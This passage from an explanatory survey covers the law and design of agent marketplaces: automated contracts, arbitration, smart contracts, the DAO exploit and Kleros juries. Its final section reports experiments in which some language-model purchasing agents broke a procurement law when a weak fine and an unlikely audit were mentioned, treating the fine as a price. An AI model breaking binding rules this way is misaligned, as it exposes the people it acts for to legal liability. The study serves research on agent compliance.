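Researchers had made more progress on who should control the rules within a system. They drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis describe how she divided rules into several levels. Operational rules govern everyday matters, such as how much water each farmer may take. Collective-choice rules govern how members set the operational rules. Constitutional-choice rules determine who may write the collective-choice rules, and how. Members change lower-level rules while the higher-level ones stay fixed. The higher-level rules are harder to change, so members know better what to expect.

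This could help with a problem that Pitt's group had left open in its jury protocol. A group of sellers might vote to shrink the jury just before a buyer's complaint came up. If the jury's size were a constitutional matter that could only be changed slowly, the sellers would not have time to change it before the complaint was heard.

Ostrom also identified eight principles behind institutions that last. Pitt and colleagues encoded six of them in the Event Calculus:

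1. The institution has clear boundaries, so members know who may use the resource.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Someone monitors how members use the resource.
5. Sanctions start small and increase with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Members have quick and cheap ways to resolve disputes.

In the simulations, these principles helped institutions last and keep their members. This is encouraging for systems whose agents share a resource such as computing power or electricity, but it is weaker evidence for a marketplace where two strangers trade once, because neither has much to lose if the institution fails.

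They did not encode the other two principles, which are that institutions managing large resources should be nested within larger ones and that outside authorities should not challenge the members' right to make their own rules. If outside authorities don't recognize that right, a marketplace could adopt its rules fairly and decide that the German company owes $388, and the company could still ask a German court to disregard the decision. The marketplace cannot solve this by adding another rule, because recognition depends on governments and courts.

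## How national law treats agents' contracts and private rulings, 1999 to 2026

A marketplace can rule that the German company owes $388 for its records. But a court will respect that ruling only if, under national law, the agents' messages created a contract between the companies and the companies agreed to let a private judge settle their disputes. American states began passing laws on contracts between programs in 1999. Arbitration law is much older and developed on the assumption that arbitrators are people.

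### How an agent's act becomes its principal's

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for American states. Its section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The two companies could therefore have a contract for 10,000 records even though no employee had seen the order. Section 14 does not settle what "cleaned" means, because it leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

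The name "electronic agent" is a little misleading, because an agent in law is normally a person with authority to act for another. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left courts free to read the definition as covering them.

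Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the American law firm Proskauer. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000, has a similar rule that also applies in New York.

The United Nations (2005) adopted a convention on electronic communications in international contracts. Under Article 12, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. The convention took effect in March 2013. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, lists 21 parties, including Singapore and Russia but not Germany or the United States. The convention could still apply to the data order if the agents had chosen the law of a member country such as Singapore.

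German courts reach much the same result without it. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that a statement generated by a computer system comes from the person who uses the system. Courts interpret the statement as a human reader would understand it, regardless of how the software processed it.

The 2005 convention also defines when an electronic message is sent and received. A message is sent when it leaves the sender's system, and received when the addressee can retrieve it at the address they designated. Other law determines which moment counts. Under the UN sales convention, the contract begins when the acceptance arrives, but the buyer loses the right to withdraw the order as soon as the seller sends the acceptance. In the earlier example, the German buyer's agent withdrew the order before the acceptance arrived but two seconds after the seller's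 agent sent it, so the withdrawal would have been too late.

### Unexpected orders

In July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which goes into more detail about who is responsible for an agent. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments of the law in 2024, and a status table dated 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026) still had no column for it.

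Article 7 of the model law lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an agent's actions, for example by both accepting a marketplace's rules. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The attribution stands even if the result is unexpected. If the German company's agent orders $400 of records, the order is the company's, even if nobody there expected it.

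Whether the seller may rely on such an order is a separate matter, covered by Article 8, which countries can leave out when they enact the law. The seller may not rely on the order if two conditions hold:

1. The German company could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order.
2. The seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

Suppose the company had limited its agent to $200. If the agent sent the seller a signed copy of that limit with the $400 order, the seller would have trouble enforcing the order. If the limit appeared only in the agent's private instructions, the company would probably have to pay. The parties can agree on a different rule.

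Most legal systems treat human agents similarly. A company that leads outsiders to believe its employee has authority to buy usually has to honour the employee's purchases, even if it secretly told the employee not to buy. American courts would have to extend this rule to software by analogy, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent.

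Article 8 would give some protection to the manufacturer in Bridget McCormack's example, whose misconfigured agent accepts a harmful clause in 12,000 transactions over a weekend. The supplier could hardly claim it thought the manufacturer expected the clause if it had written the clause to catch careless agents, but it would have a better case if it had used the same clause with human buyers for years.

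### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known ruling on mistakes in contracts made between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and one of its programs placed most of the orders that kept the market liquid. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program to match. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders, so there were soon few offers left on Quoine's exchange.

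Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it bought ether for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The market price of ether was about 0.04 bitcoin, but the firm's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin so that the program would keep running if there were too few orders.

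In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, though the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract if one party was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. But no person on either side had known that the trades were happening. Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. They found that he had no such knowledge.

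They also found that the two traders were not mistaken about a term of the contract. A trader may have wrongly assumed that the exchange was working properly, but that assumption was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades, because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

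Quoine had also tried to rely on its own rules. A risk notice on its website warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", and its user agreement claimed a right to change the terms without notice. But the agreement also described completed orders as irreversible, and the court held that nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel the trades by itself. A marketplace can have that power only if users accept the rule as part of their contract. The guide to UNCITRAL's model law mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous trades.

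The majority's test in *Quoine* depends on the program being deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same input in the same way. The test is harder to apply to a language model, which can respond differently to the same input and may set prices that no programmer chose. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count in such a case.

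Suppose the German company's agent mistakenly offers $40,000 for the $400 order, and the seller's agent accepts. Nobody at the Delaware company foresaw this, so a strict reading of *Quoine* would let the seller keep the money, even if its agent's log contains the words "this price looks like an error". Under Article 8, more sensibly, the seller could not rely on the offer, because a reasonable seller would have realised that the buyer did not expect to pay a hundred times the usual price.

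### Making a private ruling binding

If two companies have agreed to arbitrate, a court will normally enforce the award without checking whether the arbitrator was right. The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that could invalidate any contract. A court can set an award aside for fraud, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or a decision beyond the arbitrator's powers, but not for an ordinary error.

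The New York Convention of 1958 extends this across borders. Germany, the United States and about 170 other countries have joined it. If one party sues despite an arbitration agreement, a court in a member country must send the case to arbitration when the other party asks. A court may refuse to enforce a foreign award on only seven grounds:

| Ground for refusal | How it could arise in the data order |
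|---|---|
| The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked legal capacity | The companies never accepted an arbitration clause |
| The losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case | The notice went only to an agent that the German company had shut down |
| The award covers matters the parties did not submit | The arbitrator also rules on an earlier order |
| The tribunal or procedure was not what the parties had agreed | The marketplace replaces a promised human panel with a program |
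| The award is not yet binding, or a court where it was made has set it aside | The arbitration took place in a country that annuls awards made by programs |
| National law does not allow arbitration of the subject | Unlikely in a dispute over price |
| Enforcement would violate the country's public policy | The award makes the buyer pay for personal data that was illegal to sell |

Most of these grounds protect consent and a fair procedure, so a marketplace that wants enforceable rulings should keep proof of both. A log showing that 300 records failed is of little use unless the marketplace can also show that the German company agreed to arbitrate and received notice of the case.

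The 1958 convention requires a written agreement, which it describes as one that the parties signed or that appears in an exchange of letters or telegrams. UNCITRAL says the 2005 convention was meant to remove obstacles such as these formal requirements. For agreements between businesses, German law already accepts messages that leave proof of the agreement, so the agents' logs might be enough. Electronic awards raise similar doubts about form. In February 2026, governments moved from discussing these doubts to drafting a solution, according to CPR's *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards*.

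Courts may also object to a procedure designed for many small cases. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a US appeals court refused to send ticket buyers to arbitration under a private provider's rules for mass claims. Those rules allowed decisions in a few test cases to bind claimants who had no chance to take part, and the court held that the agreement was too unfair to enforce under California law. A marketplace that used one ruling on the word "cleaned" to decide thousands of other orders could meet the same objection, though courts protect companies less than consumers.

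### Whether a machine may be the arbitrator

Some countries require the arbitrator to be human. The Dutch code of civil procedure lets parties appoint any natural person with legal capacity, and Portugal's arbitration law of 2011 has a similar rule. The French code requires a natural person in domestic arbitration but not in international arbitration. If the parties to a domestic case name an organisation, it may only administer the case.

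The Federal Arbitration Act does not specify that arbitrators must be people. This is weak evidence that a program would qualify, since nobody drafting a statute in 1925 had reason to exclude programs.

If the two companies used a program as sole arbitrator in the Netherlands, the loser could ask a Dutch court to annul the award, and a German court could then refuse to enforce it. In a country with no such rule, the winner could argue that the New York Convention protects the tribunal the parties chose. The loser could reply that a program's output is not an award, or that enforcing it would violate public policy. Both arguments are reasonable, and the convention's text does not settle which is right.

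The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems used in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk and requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The parties can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the program decides. Contracts for commodities often make an independent surveyor's report on quality final. The data order could similarly require the buyer to pay four cents for each record that passes a named version of a checking program. The program's count would then be part of the price formula, which a court could enforce like any other term. However, an unpaid seller would have to sue for the price and would have no arbitral award to enforce abroad. This approach also works only for what the program can measure.

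In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and submit documents without a hearing. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, the parties check the summaries, and the system then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. The association planned to extend the service to other industries and larger claims in 2026.

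This design should satisfy even the Dutch rule because a person issues the award, provided that person actually decides the case. If an arbitrator signed every draft after a few seconds, the loser could argue that the arbitrator had not really made the decision. The data order would have fallen outside the service's scope at launch, and a human review would cost more than the $12 in dispute.

### Why a rulebook is rarely the governing law

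A marketplace's own rulebook cannot entirely replace Delaware or German law in a European court. Courts and scholars generally read the European Union's Rome I Regulation as letting the parties choose only the law of a country. In 2005 the European Commission proposed letting parties choose internationally recognised principles of contract law, but the final regulation left this out. Its preamble allows parties to incorporate non-state rules into their contract, but those rules apply as contract terms and the law of some country still governs.

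In a 2004 English case, a financing agreement with a Bahraini bank was governed by English law "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". The borrowers argued that the deal was really a loan at interest, which Islamic law prohibits. The Court of Appeal held that only a country's law could govern a contract, and that the reference to Sharia was too general to incorporate particular rules. It applied English law alone, and the borrowers lost. A marketplace's rulebook would be specific enough to incorporate into a contract, but it would have no higher status than the contract's other terms.

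Arbitrators have more freedom than judges to apply private rules. UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, which Germany has enacted, requires them to apply the "rules of law" that the parties chose, which can include rules not made by any state. The two companies could therefore have an arbitrator decide their dispute under the marketplace's rulebook, although a German judge could not treat that rulebook as governing law.

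Mandatory rules limit both routes. Under Rome I, a Delaware business that directs its sales at Germany cannot use a choice of Delaware law to take away the protection that German law guarantees to consumers. For example, when a German household's agent buys a lamp online, the household normally has 14 days to return it without giving a reason, even if the marketplace treats all sales as final.

Consumers in the EU can also often avoid arbitration. German law requires a consumer's arbitration agreement to be in a separate document that both parties have signed by hand or with a qualified electronic signature, so a clause that an agent accepts during checkout would not meet this test. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an award if the arbitration clause was unfair to the consumer, even if the consumer did not raise the point in the arbitration. American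 courts enforce such clauses much more readily. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule that protected consumers' ability to bring class actions. A marketplace's arbitration procedure may therefore bind its American users but not its European ones.

Businesses have fewer protections, but they can't contract out of every legal rule. In 1999 the Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an arbitration award that conflicts with the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, if national law allows annulment on grounds of public policy. If two sellers' agents agreed to fix the price of data, sending the agreement to arbitration would not make it enforceable.

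### Private rulings on domain names

In 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a private system of rules that has operated worldwide ever since. It deals with people who register a company's name as a web address in order to exploit it.

A chain of contracts makes the policy binding. ICANN requires the registrars that sell domain names to apply it, and the registrars require their customers to accept it. A trademark owner who files a complaint must prove three things:

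1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The holder has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
3. The holder registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

A panel of one or three people decides the case, usually from documents. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles thousands of domain name disputes a year, charges $1,500 for one panellist to decide a case about up to five names. The panel can order the registrar to cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it cannot award money.

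The registrar must wait ten business days and then carries out the order itself, so the winner doesn't need to go to court in the holder's country. If the holder shows within that time that it has sued in an appropriate court, the registrar leaves the name where it is until the lawsuit ends.

Courts do not have to follow a UDRP panel's decision. One panel ordered a company to transfer barcelona.com to the city council of Barcelona. The company sued in the United States, and in 2003 an appeals court gave the panel's decision no deference and ruled that the company's use of the name was lawful under American law. Another American appeals court held the same year that UDRP proceedings are not arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act, so the act's limits on judicial review do not apply.

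The UDRP works without the special legal protection given to arbitration awards because the registrar controls the disputed asset and few losers think a lawsuit is worth the cost. Panels also decide a narrow question, and the remedy is simple. They would find it much harder to decide whether a seller had cleaned 10,000 records properly, and if the loser owed money, the registrar would have nothing to transfer. A marketplace can get nearly the same control as a registrar by holding the buyer's payment in escrow.

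### The data order in court

The marketplace could greatly improve its position by adding two sentences to its rulebook. The first would say that a buyer has to pay only for records that pass the named check, and the second would make this price reduction the buyer's only remedy for records that fail.

Suppose both companies accepted the rulebook when they registered. The German company then keeps the 9,700 good records but refuses to pay anything, citing the Delaware statute that lets a buyer reject an imperfect delivery. The seller sues in Germany. The court would probably find that the agents had made a valid contract, and it would treat the rulebook as part of the terms. Delaware's sales statute lets the parties agree on their own remedy, but the buyer can still use the statutory ones unless the contract makes the agreed remedy exclusive, as the second sentence does. The parties' agreement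 also overrides the UN sales convention. The court should therefore reach $388 under either text, and it no longer needs to decide which one applies.

An arbitration clause would let the seller obtain an award and ask a German court to enforce it, but the fees would far exceed $388. Escrow is more useful for a single order because the marketplace can pay out as soon as it rules, and a company that objects would have to sue to get its money back. The arbitration clause would matter more if the same complaint arose in thousands of orders, or if the marketplace had never held the money.

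Neither device would help if the 10,000 records contained personal details that the seller had no right to sell. A German court could refuse to enforce the contract or the award, and a data-protection authority could pursue the buyer for using the file, even though the marketplace had already paid the seller.

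## Rules executed on blockchains and juries paid in tokens, 2015 to 2023

A marketplace that holds the German company's $400 in escrow can enforce its own rulings, but both companies have to trust it with the money. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, offered a way to do without a trusted operator. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of, and Ethereum's computers also run programs stored on the ledger. These programs, called smart contracts, move assets when the conditions in their code are met. *From Code to Court and Beyond* gives the example of travel insurance that pays out automatically when an airline cancels a flight.

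### Escrow without an escrow agent

A simple smart contract for the data order would have four functions:

```
deposit():    the buyer pays $400 into the contract
deliver(h):   the seller records h, the hash of the file
accept():     if the buyer calls this, send $400 to the seller
refund():     if the deadline has passed and there is no hash,
              return $400 to the buyer
```

This is regimentation applied to money. After the deposit, the buyer cannot take the $400 back early, and no operator can steal it. Smart contracts also seemed to offer a way to enforce agreements worldwide without a state. Someone who wins a lawsuit may still have to find the loser's assets in another country, but the smart contract already holds the money and works the same way in Germany and Delaware.

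If the file arrives with 300 bad records, the contract can't detect them from the hash. The seller's agent can send a worthless file if the contract pays as soon as the seller records a hash. But if the contract pays only when the buyer accepts, the buyer's agent can keep the file and leave the $400 locked up.

The designer could put the checking program into the contract, but then the records would have to go onto a public ledger, where anyone could copy them. An oracle, a service that reports outside facts to the contract, avoids publishing the records but makes whoever runs it the judge. Schuh (2026) writes in *Accord*, a design for an arbitration system on another blockchain, Solana, that smart contracts "execute agreed code and do not judge".

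### The attack on The DAO

The code can also be wrong. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose token holders voted on what to finance. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, it sold tokens from 30 April to 25 May 2016 and raised about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $150 million.

Holders could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new "child DAO". The code for this paid out before it updated the holder's balance. In simplified form, the attack worked like this:

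1. The attacker's program, with a claim to 100 ether, asks to split.
2. The DAO finds a balance of 100 and sends 100 ether.
3. The payment triggers the attacker's program, which asks to split again before the first request has finished.
4. The DAO still finds a balance of 100, so it sends another 100.

Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account. On 17 June the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether into a child DAO. This was nearly a third of the fund and was worth roughly $60 million.

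According to the AI Incident Database, the child DAO's rules prevented withdrawals for 27 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. On 20 July they carried out a hard fork, a change to the network's software that leaves any computer rejecting it on a separate ledger. The fork moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Osterrieder (2025) describes the fork in lecture slides as a one-time manual edit.

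In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2016), someone claiming to be the attacker said they had studied the code and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. The argument had some force because The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any English description of it. Supporters of the fork regarded the withdrawals as theft through a bug. They also worried about leaving the attacker with about 4 per cent of a currency worth only $1.5 billion in total.

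Opponents thought reversing the transfers defeated the purpose of a blockchain. Fortune (2016) reported their complaint that influential people who lobbied for the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to gain. Some opponents kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's holdings remained largely intact. By September, its currency had a market value of $119 million.

The fork showed that the people who ran Ethereum's software could overrule its code if enough of them agreed. Ethereum therefore had a rule of change, in Hart's sense, that nobody had written into The DAO. But a fork is no help in ordinary disputes, since thousands of people won't edit a ledger over $12 of bad records. The DAO was also subject to national law. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that DAO tokens were securities under federal law (National Law Review, *SEC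 Report of Investigation Concludes that DAO Tokens Were Securities*, 2017).

### How Kleros decides a case

Kleros, a project that began in 2017, lets a smart contract refer a dispute to human jurors. Its founders had in mind cases like that of a French entrepreneur who is unhappy with a website she bought from a programmer in Guatemala for a couple of hundred dollars. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, set out the procedure, which would apply to the data order as follows:

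1. The escrow contract names a Kleros court, the number of jurors and the possible rulings, such as "pay the seller in full" or "return $12 to the buyer". Jurors may also refuse to arbitrate.
2. People who want to serve as jurors stake a token called PNK in that court, meaning they lock it up as a deposit. The program draws jurors at random, and someone who stakes twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn. It can draw the same person twice, which gives that person two votes. Opening many accounts therefore brings no advantage.
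3. The parties submit evidence. Each juror first records a hash of their vote combined with a random number, which hides the vote from the other jurors. They reveal both later, and the contract checks them against the hash.
4. The ruling with the most votes wins, and the escrow contract pays out accordingly.
5. A dissatisfied party can appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31.

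Appeals make bribery more expensive because an attacker has to bribe a larger panel of jurors each time. If someone buys a majority of the tokens, the last defence is to fork the token, PNK, much as Ethereum's users forked their ledger.

### What three jurors earn

Jurors who vote for the losing side forfeit a fixed deposit. The winning side shares these deposits and the fees:

```
payment per winning vote = (fees + lost deposits) / winning votes
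```

Suppose three jurors decide whether the German company gets its $12 discount. The fee is $5 per juror and the deposit at risk is $20. (Kleros pays fees in ether and takes deposits in PNK, but dollars are simpler.) If there is no appeal, the first juror's gain or loss depends on the other two:

| Votes of the other two jurors | First juror votes for the discount | First juror votes against it |
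|---|---|---|
| Both for | Gains $5 | Loses $20 |
| One for, one against | Gains $17.50 | Gains $17.50 |
| Both against | Loses $20 | Gains $5 |

In the middle row, the first juror decides the case and splits $15 of fees and one lost deposit with the juror who agreed. If each of the others has an independent chance q of voting for the discount, the first juror's average advantage from voting for it, in dollars, is:

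```
25q² − 25(1 − q)²  =  25(2q − 1)
```

This is positive whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.8, voting for the discount is worth $15 more than voting against it. The formula does not depend on whether the buyer deserves the discount.

Jurors also need a reason to read the evidence. Lesaege and colleagues compare a careful juror with a lazy one who guesses, assuming that all the other jurors are careful. With the same fee and deposit, a careful juror who finds the final answer 90% of the time earns an average of $4.98 minus the value of the time spent, while one who flips a coin loses an average of about $6.

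But if the court sides with sellers in 85 per cent of cases, a juror who always votes for the seller earns $3.59 without reading the evidence. Reading it is worthwhile only if it takes less than $1.39 of the juror's time. The deposit would have to exceed about $83 to make voting this way unprofitable, and a deposit that large might deter careful jurors too.

### Does the payment reward truth?

Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Many people who have to meet a stranger in New York but can't communicate will choose noon at Grand Central Terminal, because they expect the stranger to choose it too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Lesaege and colleagues argue that honesty is the focal point for jurors, because each expects the others to vote for the fair result, which makes voting for it the best way to get paid. They accept that honest jurors will sometimes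 lose money, but think the system works as long as these jurors gain more than they lose overall.

*Guessing Is Not Judging*, a 2026 post by Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller, objects that real disputes often have no focal point, because the parties would usually settle if the answer were obvious. This objection is too strong for small online sales. A seller who sent an empty file may still hope to be paid, and jurors should easily agree about that case.

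The objection is much more convincing when 97 per cent of the records are clean and the order does not define "cleaned". Jurors might settle on a halfway compromise or follow a shared prejudice, and they would be paid just as much for it. Hochgürtel adds that even a correct prediction is not a judgment, because arbitrators weigh reasons and try to persuade one another, and concludes that such votes are not arbitral awards.

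In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an online discussion, an Ethereum Foundation researcher raised the case of a juror who has an argument that would change the others' minds but no chance to present it. That juror does better by voting with the expected majority. Appeals reduce this problem because payments in every round depend on the final ruling. If a later panel sides with a juror who was outvoted two to one, that juror collects all $15 in fees and the other two jurors' deposits, for a total of $55. But someone has to pay for the appeal, and seven jurors at $5 each would cost $35, nearly three times the sum in dispute.

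Larger panels are also not always more accurate. Schuh uses a formula dating back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. If each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority vote is right in 78 per cent of cases with three jurors and 87 per cent with seven. If the question is misleading and each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 35 per cent of cases with three jurors and 29 per cent with seven.

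As of 2020, no study had measured how often Kleros juries were wrong, and *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) called it a conjecture that truth was the jurors' focal point. Kleros staff later gave language models 99 real customer claims against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. As they report in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, ChatGPT 5.5 sided with the customer three times and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 14 times, closer to the human jurors' record. The next version of Claude decided 11 of the cases differently from Opus 4.7, ten of them in the company's favour. The test shows that the choice of judge affects the outcome, but without an independent answer to each case it can't show which judge was right.

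### What Kleros has decided

Kleros has handled a modest number of cases. On its help page, it reports deciding more than a thousand since 2018, with over 760 active jurors in 23 courts. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) puts the total at more than 1,500, compared with fewer than 50 for Aragon Court, a similar system. In a later grant application, Kleros reports over 2,000 across two blockchains. The World Intellectual Property Organization receives more domain name disputes than that in a single year.

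Many of the cases, unlike the data order, are about whether an entry, such as a label for a blockchain address, meets the written criteria for a public list. In its 2026 update, Kleros counts 508 of these disputes in its Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025. It also mentions nearly 120 cases from Lemon and fewer than 20 from pilots with local authorities in Argentina. Insurance cases have involved some larger claims. After the cryptocurrency UST lost its value in 2022, about 100 customers of one insurer made claims and 18 of these went to Kleros, according to Kleros (2022).

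*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, states that about 40 per cent of decentralised arbitration cases concern an ambiguous specification rather than whether someone acted. The figure should be treated as unsupported. Stone attributes it to Kleros data but cites only the project's home page, and Kleros does not break down its published totals by the cause of the dispute. Stone also acknowledges that the draft grew out of a brainstorming session among a panel of AI agents, which may be where the number came from.

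The general point behind the 40 per cent figure is plausible. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* scored the written rules of prediction-market contracts for ten kinds of flaw, such as failing to name a source of truth, and found that the scores helped predict which contracts people would dispute. Kleros's cases are public, so a researcher could test the figure itself by classifying a sample of them.

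### A lease in Mexico

Kleros can move money that a smart contract already holds, but it can't make a tenant pay rent. To make a decision enforceable in court, a landlord and tenant in Mexico agreed to an arbitration clause that combined Kleros with a human arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* reports that when a dispute arose, the arbitrator referred it to Kleros on 3 November 2020, and three jurors returned a decision on 23 November. Four days later, the arbitrator issued an award in Guadalajara that incorporated the decision. A Mexican court granted enforcement on 28 May 2021.

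Kleros' *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* presents this as the first time a Mexican court had enforced an award governed in substance by such a system. The court first checked that neither the clause nor the proceedings broke any law. But it enforced an award signed by a human arbitrator, and the operative part of that award did not mention Kleros. The tenant seems not to have contested enforcement, as a reader of the Wolters Kluwer article pointed out, so the court may never have heard the arguments against the procedure.

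A tenant who did object could have questioned whether the arbitrator or the jurors had decided the case. The clause directed the arbitrator to incorporate the Kleros decision "to govern the substance of the ruling". If this was binding, three anonymous jurors had made the real decision, but if not, the arbitrator could have ignored the jury that the parties had chosen. Because the award was Mexican, the case did not test whether a foreign court would enforce a similar award under the New York Convention.

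### Arbitrators with keys

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, tried to make such arrangements routine. Parties can adopt its *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules*, published on 22 April 2021, by adding one sentence to a contract or to the code of a digital asset.

Rule 4 makes the outcome of any "automatic dispute resolution process" legally binding on the parties. The definition covers a process that automatically selects a person, a panel or an "artificial intelligence agent" and carries out the decision directly on the digital system. A Kleros vote on the $400 or a ruling by a program would qualify. But the rule does not classify the outcome as an arbitral award, so a winner who needed money from outside the escrow would probably have to sue for breach of contract.

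Other disputes go to arbitration, or to an expert if the parties have chosen one for that issue. The other side has three days to respond to a claim. The Society for Computers and Law then appoints a tribunal, which should try to decide within 30 days and need not hold a hearing. The parties can stay anonymous to each other, but they must prove their identities to the tribunal, which would make it harder for an agent's operator to escape a ruling by opening a new account.

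The rules still rely on the English courts. Any arbitration has its legal seat in England and Wales, and a losing party can challenge the award there on the limited grounds in the Arbitration Act 1996. Under the taskforce's guidance, parties may also use the rules to settle whether an automatic process worked as intended. For example, if a bug in the escrow contract sent the seller $4,000, the buyer could take the matter to a tribunal instead of persuading the network to fork.

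The rules also let the tribunal operate, modify or cancel a digital asset with any key available to it. The contract's designer decides whether it has such a key. If the escrow contract lets the tribunal's key move the $400, the tribunal can itself send $388 to the seller and $12 to the buyer. Otherwise it can only order the companies to act, and if one of them refuses, the other will have to go to court.

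## Experiments with language-model agents under rules and sanctions, 2025 to 2026

Agents in the early designs could follow a rule only after someone had translated it into logic or code. An agent built on a language model can read "deliver 10,000 cleaned records by noon" directly and form some view of what "cleaned" means. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the older style, such as a formula obliging agent A to pay a fee if it enters a park, with plain-English instructions in a prompt, the text a model reads before it acts.

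Some veterans of the earlier research think the builders of the new agents have neglected the problem of getting an agent to obey a rule it can read. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, call for norms, institutions and reputation to return to agent design, and concede that their own field failed to communicate its results. They suggest starting with a traditional agent that has explicit goals and letting a language model handle particular tasks within it. They argue that a norm matters most when someone has a good reason to break it, as in the earlier example of the speeding taxi. They doubt that a model can learn such exceptions from its training data, because the exceptions are rare and varied, but they offer no test of this.

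The old theory may not transfer easily to language models, however. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the theory assumes designers have built a mechanism for handling norms into each agent. Nobody designed such a mechanism into a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a model responds to a rule.

### A fine that reduced compliance

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took five days longer. The models were told that the law now required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. With no other pressure, ten of the models complied every time.

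The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely to catch a violation and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Under the deterrence condition, a sanction works if its size times the chance of detection exceeds the gain, so a self-interested buyer would be expected to break the rule. The condition also predicts a violation when there is no fine, but the models had nearly always complied without one. Mentioning the weak fine cut compliance from 100 to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for its Gemma 4. Five other models still complied every time.

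Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. Sellers' agents may likewise treat an announced $12 discount for 300 bad records as the price of skipping the cleaning.

Compliance across all conditions ranged from 43.5 per cent for one model to 89.5 per cent for another, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would do well. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so a judge could usually tell from a log that the agent had known about the rule.

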